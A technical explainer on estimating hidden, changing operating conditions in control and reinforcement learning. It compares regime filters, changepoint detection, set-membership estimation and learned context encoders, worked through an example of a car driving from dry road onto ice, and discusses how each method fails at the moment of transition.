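# Inferring hidden operating conditions when dynamics change, and why single estimates fail at the transition

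## Controlling a system whose operating conditions are hidden

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot, a walking robot's balance software and a car's braking logic. To choose a good command, a controller needs some model of how the machine will respond, and the response depends on conditions that no sensor measures. For example, a drone may pick up a parcel of unknown weight, the wind may change direction, a motor may wear and deliver less force, or a tyre may meet ice. When two agents share a task, the partner's strategy is also a hidden condition, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) models it as a hidden parameter that can change partway through the task.

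Such unmeasured conditions are called the context. A controller can often infer the context from how the machine moves, and while the context stays constant, the estimate tends to improve with every measurement. When the context changes without notice, the controller acts for a while on an outdated estimate. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, argues that in fields such as autonomous driving, the critical risk often lies in this interval, while the agent detects the change, interprets it and adapts.

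### The hidden variable in the dynamics

For a system that moves in discrete time steps, the problem fits in one line:

s′ = f(s, a, θ) + w

The state s holds what the sensors report, such as position and speed; a is the action, or command; s′ is the state one step later. The function f describes the machine's dynamics, w is random noise, and θ is the context. The controller chose a and gets s and s′ from the sensors, but it can infer θ only from its effect on the motion. Noise makes that effect harder to identify. If a car slows less than f predicted, it may have met ice, or its speed sensor may have given one bad reading, and the controller can seldom tell which from a single step.

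θ can be one number or several, and it can enter f in quite different ways. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, simulate a quadrotor whose context has five components: two for the wind force, two for air drag and one for the extra mass of a payload. Wind adds a push, which an opposite push can cancel. The payload is nastier, because it changes how much acceleration each unit of thrust buys. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, distinguish "soft" actuator failures, which weaken a command by some percentage, from "hard" ones, after which the command does nothing at all.

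Adaptive control and, later, reinforcement learning both arrived at this equation. Adaptive control grew out of work on flight. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how engineers in the 1950s developed controllers that adjust their own parameters in operation, because constant autopilot gains would confine high-performance aircraft to a small part of the range of conditions they meet. The MIT rule, published in 1958, changes a controller parameter p at the rate −k·e·(∂e/∂p), where e is the gap between actual and desired output and k sets the speed of adjustment. This moves p in whichever direction shrinks the error. The rule can make a system unstable when the adjustment lags behind the error, and researchers later replaced it with laws built on stability proofs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule from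 states to actions) by trial and error. Context-conditioned methods train one policy across many contexts and give it a summary of recent experience along with the state. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) traces these methods from RL², a 2016 system that keeps the summary in the memory of a recurrent neural network, to PEARL and VariBAD, which treat recent experience as evidence about a latent task. Adaptive control has the stronger theory, mostly for systems whose equations a designer can write down. Learned policies can handle systems without known equations, but *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods typically have no explicit mechanism for keeping the system safe while they adapt.

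### How the context moves over time

How useful old data are depends on how θ changes over time. In the simplest case, θ stays fixed for an episode, which is one complete run of the task. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) describe an agent swinging a bat of unknown length. The length stays fixed during a swing, and the agent knows when it has picked up a new bat, so every measurement since the start of the swing is evidence about the same θ. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) restates a later extension in which θ moves from one episode to the next.

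A drifting context changes a little at every step, so old measurements gradually become less useful. AL-Sunni and colleagues produced something close to this on a real quadrotor by hanging a mass from it on a rope. The mass kept swinging, so the force on the vehicle kept changing. They then cut the rope in flight, causing a jump, in which the dynamics changed abruptly from one step to the next. Measurements from before the cut no longer described the vehicle.

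*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) argues that many real contexts stay stable for a while and then change abruptly, as network bandwidth roughly does. In the paper's model, the environment randomly draws a context and a segment length, keeps the context for that many steps, and then draws both again. Ren and colleagues instead assume a Markov chain over a finite number of contexts, in which the next context depends on the current one. In a plain Markov chain, the chance of a change at the next step is the same however long the current context has lasted. The segment lengths in Chen and colleagues' model can follow other distributions, so the time since the last change can carry information about when the next will come.

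A regime is a value or range of θ that persists for a while, such as "dry road" or "ice", and a regime transition is the moment when one regime gives way to another. Regimes can return, so discarding old data has a drawback. Run and Ding observe that measurements from a past regime can mislead after a transition and become useful again when that regime returns.

### Decision processes with a hidden parameter

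The standard formal model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the history doesn't help predict the next state. This property fails when the operating condition θ is hidden. For example, two cars at the same speed with the same brake pressure slow differently if one is on ice, and the last second of motion helps tell them apart.

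Doshi-Velez and Konidaris add the missing variable to the model. Their hidden-parameter Markov decision process (HiP-MDP) is the tuple {S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ}, where Θ is the set of possible contexts and P_Θ is a prior distribution over that set. The transition probabilities become T(s′ | s, a, θ). The environment draws θ from P_Θ at the start of a task, and θ stays fixed until the next task begins. Kwon and colleagues add a cost function C with values between 0 and 1 and require the long-run average cost to stay below a chosen limit, which makes safety a constraint alongside the reward.

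A HiP-MDP is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the general model for an agent that receives only indirect observations of the state. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris explain that it is easier than the general case because the problem is an ordinary MDP once θ is known, and because θ does not change during a task, so inference only has to narrow down a constant. If a car drives onto ice mid-journey, θ is no longer constant, but the problem on either surface alone is still an ordinary MDP.

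Ren and colleagues model the switching case as a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, z), where z is the index of the current context, and the observation is s. Because the agent observes s directly, it only has to infer z, and with K candidate contexts its belief about z is a list of K probabilities. They prove that the optimal policy is a function of the state and this list. A policy that receives only the state and a single best guess therefore generally lacks information that the optimal policy uses. For example, the best guess is "dry road" whether the belief is 55% dry and 45% ice or 99% dry and 1% ice, but most drivers would want to go slower in the first case.

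### Point estimates, posteriors and plausible sets

A point estimate is one value used as if it were the true context. It may be the most probable value, the mean, the best fit to recent data, or a learned vector. The policy of Kwon and colleagues receives a short list of coefficients that a least-squares fit extracts from observed transitions. That list counts as a point estimate here, just as "friction = 0.8" does. Control theorists use the term "certainty equivalence" when a designer treats the estimate as exact.

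A posterior, or belief, is a probability distribution over contexts given the observations so far, such as "90% dry, 10% ice". The controller updates it as new measurements come in. A plausible set lists the contexts that recent data have not ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. AL-Sunni and colleagues build theirs from a model bank, a finite list of dynamics models with one for each candidate context. At every step, they score each model by its recent prediction errors. They keep every model that scores close to the best, rather than only the best one, because several may explain the motion almost equally well over a short stretch of data.

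A posterior can be used to compute the probability of a collision. A plausible set can only be used to check whether any candidate not yet ruled out leads to a collision, but it doesn't require knowing how likely ice is on the road that night, which may be unknown. A point estimate supports neither calculation, and the mean may not match any possible condition. If friction is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, for example, its mean is 0.5.

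### Safety quantities and safety filters

Designers usually want to know θ because it determines a safety quantity, which is a number used to make a safety decision. Examples are the stopping distance of a car, the clearance between a drone and a post, and the probability of a collision in the next few seconds.

A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failure. The filter has to look ahead because an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

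One common way to look ahead is the control barrier function, or CBF. The designer picks a function h of the state that is non-negative in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter lets an action through only if

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

where s′ is the next state that the model predicts for that action. A cart 10 m from a wall, with h as the distance to the wall and α = 0.2, must still be at least 8 m away after the next step.

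If the condition holds at every step, the lower bound on the cart's distance falls from 10 m to 8, 6.4, 5.1 m and so on. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) describes this as exponential decay. The bound never turns negative, so a system that starts safe stays safe. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that a smaller α forces a slower approach and keeps the state further from the boundary. At α = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

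When the proposed action a_nom fails the test, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes, found by minimising ½‖a − a_nom‖² over all actions that satisfy the condition. If the condition is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which is routine to solve. In general the discrete-time version is nonconvex, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), and sometimes no passing action exists. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails, in addition to correct optimisation.

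The condition above is first-order, which means the action must affect h within a single step. Brakes change speed first and position afterwards, so engineers chain several such conditions for many vehicles. AL-Sunni and colleagues use second-order and fourth-order versions for their simulated quadrotor.

The filter's weak spot is the predicted s′, because computing f(s, a, θ) requires a value for θ. Suppose the cart's model predicts that the command "2 m forward" moves the cart 2 m, but the cart has since rolled onto a slope where the same command moves it 3 m. The filter passes the command, and the cart ends up 7 m from the wall when the condition required 8 m. The cart hasn't crashed yet, but the condition, which the safety argument needs to hold at every step, has failed without the filter detecting it.

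### A car that passes from dry road to ice

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) passes from a dry road onto ice. Its maximum deceleration is μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road and g is 9.81 m/s², so its shortest stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2μg).

| Surface | Friction μ | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Obstacle 60 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.8 | 25.5 m | 34.5 m to spare |
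| Ice | 0.2 | 101.9 m | 41.9 m too short |

Both friction values are round numbers assumed for illustration. The model bank that AL-Sunni and colleagues use for a small race car covers friction values from 0.1 to 1.1, so neither is unreasonable. The car gets one noisy friction measurement every 0.1 s and travels 2 m between measurements. The obstacle is 60 m ahead when the tyres reach the ice.

Using a friction coefficient of 0.8, the controller calculates that the car can travel another 34.5 m, about 1.7 s or 17 measurements, before it must brake. But the true value is 0.2, and the car can no longer stop in time. Even with full braking from the first metre of ice, it reaches the obstacle at 12.8 m/s. If the controller waits until 25.5 m remain, the stopping distance on a dry road, the car arrives at 17.3 m/s. To stop within 60 m on ice, the car would have had to enter at 15.3 m/s or less,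 but the controller had no reason to slow it beforehand because the dry-road calculation left 34.5 m to spare.

In the seconds after the car reaches the ice, the first low readings might still be noise, and the controller must choose what friction to assume. A controller that always assumed ice would avoid the crash, but it would also hold the car to 15.3 m/s on every dry road with 60 m of clear view. If it assumes a dry road until the measurements show otherwise, it may use up distance the car needs for braking. If it switches to 0.2 at the first low reading, it will brake hard for every faulty one. It can also keep both values for a while and pick a speed that is tolerable under each, which slows the trip whenever the alarm is false.

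## Representing and updating what is known about the context

To choose between 0.8 and 0.2 in those first seconds, the controller must combine each new reading with what it inferred from earlier ones. It can't reprocess the whole journey ten times a second, so it keeps a summary and revises it after every transition. Most kinds of summary work well while the context stays constant but behave very differently once it changes.

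### What one measurement is worth

Suppose each friction reading y is the true value plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The evidence a reading gives for ice over dry road is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

ln [p(y | ice) / p(y | dry)] = [(y − 0.8)² − (y − 0.2)²] / (2 × 0.3²) = 6.67 × (0.5 − y)

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A reading of 0.2, the average on ice, gives 2 nats in favour of ice and multiplies the odds of ice by e² ≈ 7.39. A reading of 0.8 divides them by the same factor. The evidence from a single reading has a standard deviation of 2 nats, so on ice about one reading in six favours dry road.

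### A filter over a list of regimes

When the designer can list the regimes, the controller stores a probability for each. After each new measurement, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by the likelihood of the measurement under that regime, then rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For two regimes, this is equivalent to adding the natural log of each measurement's likelihood ratio to a running total of the log odds.

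If the filter assumes that the regime never changes, its running total recovers too slowly when the road turns icy. Starting from even odds, 50 average dry readings take the total to −100 nats, and it takes 50 average icy readings to bring it back to zero. Those icy readings take 5 seconds, or 100 m at 20 m/s, but the obstacle is 60 m away. After the 30 readings that fit into those 60 m, the filter still puts the odds of ice at about one in 2 × 10¹⁷. If a program stores the probability of ice as an ordinary double-precision number, it rounds to exactly zero after about 37 seconds of dry road, and no later evidence can raise it.

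The standard repair is a hazard rate h, the assumed probability that the regime changes at any one step. Before each measurement, the filter moves a little probability between the regimes. If b is the belief in ice,

b⁻ = (1 − h) b + h (1 − b)

and Bayes' rule then turns b⁻ into the new b. With more than two regimes, a matrix of switching probabilities replaces h, and each regime collects probability from all the others according to how likely each switch is.

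With h = 0.01, the belief in ice is 0.16% after each average dry reading, and the hazard step raises it to 1.15% just before the next. Once the tyres reach the ice, each reading shifts the log-odds by 2 nats towards ice instead of away from it.

| Icy reading | Belief before | After the hazard step | As odds | Odds × 7.39 | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 1.15% | 0.0117 | 0.0863 | 7.9% |
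| 2 | 7.9% | 8.8% | 0.0963 | 0.712 | 41.6% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 41.8% | 0.717 | 5.30 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 83.4% | 5.04 | 37.2 | 97.4% |

The belief in ice passes 50% at the third reading, 6 m onto the ice. The length of the dry stretch no longer matters, because the hazard step always returns the belief in ice to at least 1%. That is log-odds of −4.6 nats, which three average readings outweigh. Real sequences are less regular than this one, because a misleading reading lowers the belief in ice and more readings are then needed.

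The protection makes false alarms more likely on dry road. The next table repeats the calculation for three hazard rates. Its last column gives the approximate chance that one unlucky reading on dry road is enough to raise the belief in ice above 50%.

| Hazard rate | Belief after 1, 2, 3 and 4 icy readings | Single-reading false alarm on dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8%, 7%, 35%, 80% | 1 in 170,000 (every 4.7 hours) |
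| 0.01 | 8%, 42%, 84%, 97% | 1 in 1,600 (every 2.6 minutes) |
| 0.1 | 49%, 88%, 97%, 98% | 1 in 47 (every 4.7 seconds) |

Runs of moderately low readings also cause false alarms. Even so, cutting the hazard from 0.1 to 0.001 is worthwhile, because it removes nearly all the single-reading alarms and delays detection by only two readings, or 4 m.

A hazard that works well may not match how often the surface actually changes. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) points out that a constant hazard implies a geometric distribution of regime durations, with a mean of 1/h steps. At h = 0.01, that means a new surface every 10 seconds on average. If ice patches actually occur about once an hour, the matching hazard is 1 in 36,000, and the filter needs about six average readings instead of three to detect one. A designer may still choose 0.01 because a late alarm does more harm than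 a false one, but then the 1% belief in ice on a dry road reflects caution and shouldn't be used as a frequency in a collision calculation.

The filter also assumes that the true regime is one of its candidates. On packed gravel or wet leaves with a friction of 0.5, the readings favour neither candidate surface on average, so the belief swings back and forth with the noise. The probabilities still sum to 1, so they don't indicate that both candidates are wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't check how well the best candidate predicts the readings, but a designer can add such a check.

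### One estimator per regime

A system that knows its regime often still has other quantities to estimate. The car's speed sensor is also noisy, and a drone with a failed motor still has to estimate its own tilt. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which stores a mean and a covariance and updates both with each measurement. But the right estimate depends on the whole history of regimes, which is hidden. Two regimes over 50 steps have 2⁵⁰ possible histories, about 10¹⁵, and computing the exact posterior requires a Kalman filter for each one.

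The interacting multiple model estimator (IMM) keeps just one Kalman filter per regime and blends them at every step. For regime j, it first asks which regime the system probably came from, and gives regime i the weight

w(i | j) = T_ij b_i / Σ_k T_kj b_k

where T_ij is the probability of a switch from i to j. Filter j then starts from the weighted average of all the filters' means. Its starting covariance is the weighted average of their covariances plus a term for how far their means lie apart. Each filter makes its prediction and absorbs the new measurement, and the likelihoods of that measurement under the different filters update the regime probabilities as before.

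On the dry road with h = 0.01, the weight w(dry | ice) is 86%. The ice filter therefore starts each step mostly from the dry filter's estimate, because if the car is on ice now, it was most probably on dry road a moment ago. This blending works for speed, which doesn't jump when the surface changes, but it pulls the ice filter's estimate of friction, a property of the surface, towards the dry value. An IMM therefore suits systems in which the regime determines the parameters and the blended quantities carry over the transition.

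### A posterior over the time since the last change

A list of regimes is hard to use when nobody knows what the next regime will look like. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) instead store a probability for each possible run length r, the number of steps since the last change, along with a short summary of the data in that run. For friction readings with known noise, the summary is the number of readings and their sum. Each new reading updates the probabilities and summaries in four steps.

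1. For each run length r, compute π_r, the probability density of the new reading given only the last r readings.
2. Multiply the stored probability by π_r (1 − H) and move it to r + 1. This is the case in which the run continues.
3. Multiply each stored probability by π_r H, add up the results and assign the sum to r = 0. This is the case in which a change has occurred.
4. Rescale the probabilities, add the reading to every run's summary and start an empty summary for the new run.

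H is again the hazard. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) notes that the recursion is essentially the same as the one for hidden Markov models. To predict the next reading, the algorithm averages the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't rely on a single date for the last change.

In step 3, with a constant hazard H, the terms for r = 0 add up to exactly H times the total, whatever the reading was. The posterior probability that the regime changed at this step therefore always equals H, so a controller cannot detect a change by waiting for that probability to rise. A change shows up a step or more later, as probability collects on short run lengths.

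Adams and MacKay also allow the hazard to depend on the run length. If P_gap(g) is the probability that a regime lasts g steps, the hazard at run length τ is H(τ) = P_gap(τ) / Σ_{t≥τ} P_gap(t). Suppose every regime lasts between 100 and 200 steps, with all lengths equally likely. The hazard is then 0 for the first 99 steps, 1/101 at step 100, 1/51 at step 150 and 1 at step 200. A detector with this schedule would ignore isolated low readings early in a regime and react quickly late in one. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to image data, recommends building such prior knowledge into the hazard when it is available and otherwise using a constant 1/λ. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ simply as a sensitivity setting, with a smaller λ giving quicker detection.

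The method assumes that the parameters before and after a change are independent, so it is robust to unexpected conditions but slow to use what it has already learned. If the prior for each new regime is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a first icy reading of 0.2 favours a new run over the 50-reading dry run by about 1.3 nats, compared with 2 nats for the filter that already had "ice, 0.2" on its list. When the car returns to dry road, the detector starts again from the prior and relearns the friction it had measured well a minute earlier.

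Storage grows with time because the most recent change could have happened at any past step. An hour of driving at ten readings a second produces 36,000 run lengths. Adams and MacKay discard the tail of the distribution once its total probability drops below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. The average computation per step is then proportional to the expected run length, although in the worst case it still grows with the amount of data. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) studies the same algorithm under a fixed storage limit.

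Adams and MacKay test their method on three recorded data sets: 4,050 magnetic-resonance measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of Dow Jones returns and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, run lengths drop to zero where the mean visibly jumps, and the predictive variance rises straight after each jump, which would suit a cautious controller. However, they make this comparison by eye and report no detection delay or false-alarm rate, and no controller acted on the output.

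### A posterior over a continuous parameter

Friction isn't really limited to two values. A Gaussian posterior stores a mean m and a variance P, and a reading y with noise variance R = 0.09 updates them by

K = P / (P + R), m ← m + K (y − m), P ← (1 − K) P

The gain K sets how far one reading moves the estimate m. With a constant parameter and a vague prior, K is 1/n at the nth reading, and m is the average of all readings so far. After 50 dry readings, the posterior is 0.80 ± 0.04. After 50 more readings on ice, it is 0.50 ± 0.03, which gives almost no probability to the correct value for either surface. The posterior narrows even though the readings disagree, because its variance depends only on how many there are.

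To keep the gain from shrinking toward zero, engineers add a process-noise variance Q to P before each measurement, on the assumption that the parameter drifts a little at every step. The gain then settles at a constant value given by K² / (1 − K) = Q / R. A gain of 0.1 corresponds to an assumed drift in friction of about 0.03 per step and a settled uncertainty of ±0.09. On ice, the estimate then takes ten readings to fall from 0.8 to 0.41. A gain of 0.3 reduces this to three readings, but it corresponds to an assumed drift of about 0.11 per step and an uncertainty of ±0.16 even on a perfectly steady road. With either gain, the estimate passes through 0.6 and 0.5 on its way down, because a single Gaussian has one peak and can't represent "either 0.8 or 0.2".

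A mixture of Gaussians can represent several possible contexts at once. It stores a weight for each Gaussian, updates each Gaussian by the formulas above, and multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the new reading under that component. If any component may jump to a new regime at each step, the number of components multiplies every time, so the program has to merge similar ones and drop those with negligible weight. Dropping components can cause the program to miss a change. A component for ice may have a weight of only 10⁻⁶ before the tyres reach the ice, and if the program has dropped it, the mixture may no longer include the correct context when they do.

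Particle filters replace formulas with samples. The program keeps, say, 1,000 candidate values of θ, weights each by the likelihood of the new measurement, and occasionally redraws the population in proportion to the weights. This works for posteriors of any shape and for dynamics that are nonlinear in θ. If the model treats θ as constant, however, redrawing only copies existing values. After 50 dry readings, the particles cluster around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The value for ice, near 0.2, is 14 standard deviations away, so there are no particles near it whose weight new measurements could increase.

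Moving each particle by a small random amount at each step restores tracking when the context drifts. To handle jumps, the program can also redraw a fixed share of the particles from the prior at each step, and this share plays the role of the hazard rate. If it redraws 1% of 1,000 particles, spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, about one of those ten lands within 0.05 of the value for ice. That is barely enough when the context is a single number, and ten new particles would almost surely miss the five-component context of the quadrotor that AL-Sunni and colleagues simulate.

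### Sets that only shrink

Everything so far needs a noise distribution. Set-membership identification needs only a bound D on how far a measurement can be off. Each measurement rules out the parameter values that would require a larger error, and the estimator keeps the values that have survived every test. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, use it for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) − Δ(x)ᵀθ + B(x)u, where ẋ is the measured rate of change of the state and u is the control input. The values compatible with a batch of measurements are

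Ξ = {θ : |ẋ − f + Δᵀθ − Bu| ≤ D}

and the update is an intersection, Θ_new = Θ_old ∩ Ξ. Because θ enters linearly, Ξ is a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds its limits. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate*, keep a point estimate inside the set as well. The distance from that point to the farthest member of the set is then a guaranteed limit on its error, which a safety filter can use as a margin.

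The guarantee holds only if the bound is at least as large as every disturbance that occurs, as Kim and Sloth (2025) state in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*. The car's noise is Gaussian, so it has no hard limit. With D = 0.9, or three standard deviations, one reading in 370 exceeds the bound, and a single such reading permanently removes the true friction from the set. At ten readings a second, this happens after 37 seconds on average. A designer must either choose a wider bound or use a conformal method to set it from past errors and accept a stated failure rate.

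Now the surface can change. The car starts with the interval from 0.1 to 1.1. A reading y is consistent with any value between y − 0.9 and y + 0.9, so after many readings the interval runs from the highest reading minus 0.9 to the lowest reading plus 0.9. Fifty dry readings typically range from 0.13 to 1.47, which leaves the interval from 0.57 to 1.03 and correctly rules out ice.

On the ice, a reading of 0.2 is consistent with friction from −0.7 to 1.1, which covers the whole interval, so nothing changes. Somewhat lower readings reduce the interval's upper bound. No reading can restore 0.2 to the interval, because the intersection of two sets contains only values found in both. The first conclusive sign of an error is an empty interval, which occurs when a reading falls below −0.33. Only about 4% of icy readings are that low, so this takes about 25 readings, or 50 m. Until then, the estimator's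 guaranteed lower bound on friction is at least 0.57, nearly three times the true value.

Lopez and colleagues prove as a lemma that the parameter set shrinks, and they count this as an advantage of set identification over point estimates, which is true when θ is constant. Their safety proof also uses the lemma. The system stays safe through each model update because the largest possible parameter error never grows. Kim and Sloth, as well as Liu and colleagues, also assume that the true parameter is constant. Letting the set grow again is easy to program, but it removes a premise of the theorem, so another argument for safety is needed.

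The obvious repair, inflation, enlarges the set by a margin ρ in every direction before each intersection. If θ has bounded variation, meaning that it can't move by more than ρ in one step, the enlarged set is again guaranteed to contain the true value. This works well for gradual changes such as tyre wear or a slowly emptying tank, but badly for a sudden change such as driving onto ice. With ρ = 0.01, the lower edge of the interval takes 37 steps to fall from 0.57 to 0.2, and the car covers 74 m in that time. To cover the jump in one step, ρ would have to be 0.6, and the interval would then span most of the possible range at every step, whatever the car had measured.

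A sliding window discards old measurements instead. The estimator keeps only the values in the original range that are consistent with all of the last W readings. With W = 10, the interval on the dry surface is typically 0.36 to 1.1, which is wider than before because fewer readings include fewer of the extremes that narrow it. Ten readings after the transition, the last dry reading has left the window, and the interval is typically 0.1 to 0.64. Until then, the window contains readings from both surfaces, and the interval can exclude the true value for the current surface.

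No choice of window removes that gap. If the context can jump to any value at any moment, it may have just jumped, so the only set strictly guaranteed to contain it is the original range cut down by the latest measurement. Any narrower set assumes that no transition has happened recently. A designer can justify that assumption with a minimum regime length or a separate change detector. A designer can also return to the full range when the set becomes empty, since an empty set proves that some assumption has failed, but as the 25-reading wait shows, the set may take many readings to become empty.

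### Scoring a bank of models over recent transitions

The model bank of AL-Sunni and colleagues scores each candidate in a list by summing its squared one-step prediction errors over a window of the last W transitions. It stores only those recent errors and needs no prior over regimes, no hazard rate and no noise distribution. It can score all candidates in parallel.

For the car, the squared errors of "ice" and "dry" differ by an average of 0.36 per reading. Dividing this by 0.18, twice the noise variance, gives the familiar 2 nats. Ranking the models in the bank by windowed score is therefore the same as running a Bayes filter on the last W readings, starting from even odds. The window discards older readings all at once, whereas the hazard discounts them gradually.

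Using a window of W readings delays detecting ice. After n icy readings, the other W − n still fit the dry-road model better, so the best-scoring model changes only when more than half the readings in the window are icy.

| Window W | Typical icy readings until "ice" scores best | Dry-road windows that favour ice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 6 (12 m) | 0.08% |
| 50 | 26 (52 m) | practically none |

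With a window of 50, the car has used up 52 of its 60 m before the ranking changes.

A model that has been ruled out can return, because each step rescores the entire bank. This is the main difference from the intersected sets, and it is more useful with a tolerance. If the bank keeps every model whose score is within 1.8 of the best, then with W = 10 ice becomes plausible again at about the third icy reading, three readings before it scores best. A larger tolerance readmits ice sooner but also keeps it plausible during more of the ordinary dry driving. How a safety filter should act on several surviving models is a separate problem. As with the regime filter, the best-scoring model may still be a poor one.

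### Learned summaries of recent history

Some systems, such as a legged robot on rubble, have no short list of possible regimes and often no equation with a friction coefficient to estimate. For these systems, a neural network called the encoder summarizes recent transitions as z, which a context-conditioned policy or dynamics model takes as input. The summary can be a single vector, as in RL², or a distribution over vectors, in which case the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z.

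How an encoder combines its inputs determines what it can forget. PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced, turns every transition c_n into a Gaussian over z and multiplies the Gaussians together:

q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Π_n N(z; μ(c_n), σ(c_n))

The product does not depend on the order of the transitions. Rakelly and colleagues chose this property deliberately, because in a fixed task transitions identify the task equally well in any order. After the regime changes, however, order matters most. Fifty dry transitions followed by fifty icy ones give the same posterior as the reverse sequence, although the car ends up on a different surface. Each factor also adds precision, so the posterior narrows with every transition, whether or not the transitions agree. This is the Gaussian filter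 with constant θ in a learned coordinate system, and it produces the same kind of confident average.

PEARL draws one z from the posterior, holds it for a whole episode, then updates the posterior from the collected data. Testing one hypothesis at a time is a sensible way to explore a new task. On six simulated control benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than earlier methods. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists it as a frequent benchmark. However, its update schedule is too slow for a context that can change mid-episode.

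*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) feeds transitions one at a time into a recurrent encoder, which outputs an updated Gaussian posterior over a latent variable m at every step. The policy receives the mean and the spread, so it can act differently when uncertainty is high. During training, a decoder learns to predict the whole episode from m, including future steps. Training also penalizes each posterior for departing from the previous one, which serves as its prior. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and an update takes one pass through the encoder. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, VariBAD came close to the best possible search strategy, whereas an agent that drew one hypothesis at a time from an exact posterior needed about six episodes to perform as well.

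A recurrent network is sensitive to the order of its inputs, so VariBAD could in principle learn to forget old observations. But nothing in its training encourages this, because tasks are assumed to be constant and one m has to explain the entire episode. In *DynaMITE-RL*, Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) tested VariBAD when the context switches within an episode. In a grid world whose rewarding goal alternated between two cells, the agent reached the first goal and then got stuck there.

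Their own method accounts for context switches, as the hazard rate did in the Bayes filter. The encoder outputs a probability that the context has just switched, and the posterior for a new segment starts from a learned prediction of what tends to follow the old context. The decoder reconstructs only the current segment. A further penalty applies whenever the belief moves away from its final value for the segment, since more data about a constant context should bring it closer to that value.

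| Simulated task (average return, higher is better) | RL² | VariBAD | DynaMITE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, moving target | −150.6 | −102.4 | −8.4 |
| Running robot, changing target speed | −513.2 | −363.5 | −146.0 |
| Same, with changing wind | −493.5 | −188.5 | −42.8 |
| Assistive arm, moving itch | 50.4 | 81.8 | 231.2 |

An ablation on pre-recorded data indicates that the model of how contexts follow one another matters most. Removing it lowered the full method's score on the moving-target task from −15.5 to −95.0, hardly better than the −102.0 of a baseline with none of the additions. Removing the consistency penalty lowered the score to −33.2. Liang and colleagues also varied the chance of a switch per step in episodes of 400 steps. As switches became more frequent, VariBAD's return fell steeply and DynaMITE-RL's fell less, until the two met when the context changed at every step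 and there was nothing stable to infer.

The gaps are large, but most of these tasks change only the goal. Only the wind task alters the forces on the robot, so the evidence for changing *dynamics* comes from one simulated runner. The scores are also average returns, which can be high even when the first steps after each switch go badly. The table doesn't establish that a distribution works better than a single vector, because VariBAD, which generally scores above RL², also has a decoder and a reconstruction objective that RL² lacks.

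*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents CASRL, an early safety application. CASRL splits the dynamics into a fixed prior model, trained without disturbances, and a learned correction that depends on a latent Gaussian variable inferred from the current episode. To choose an action, it simulates many random futures for each candidate action sequence, taking into account the uncertainty in that variable. It penalises sequences that leave the safe set too often and ranks the rest by their average result in the worst fraction of cases. A second constraint requires that the prior model alone also predict safety, as a safeguard while the learned correction is still poor.

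The tests used a cart-pole whose pole length and two masses varied between 0.2 and 1.0, and a simulated robot arm feeding a patient whose head moved unpredictably. CASRL violated its constraints less often than a baseline network that updated its weights online and didn't represent uncertainty. According to the paper, this could be because online weight updates can be unstable or because the baseline couldn't represent uncertainty, but the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

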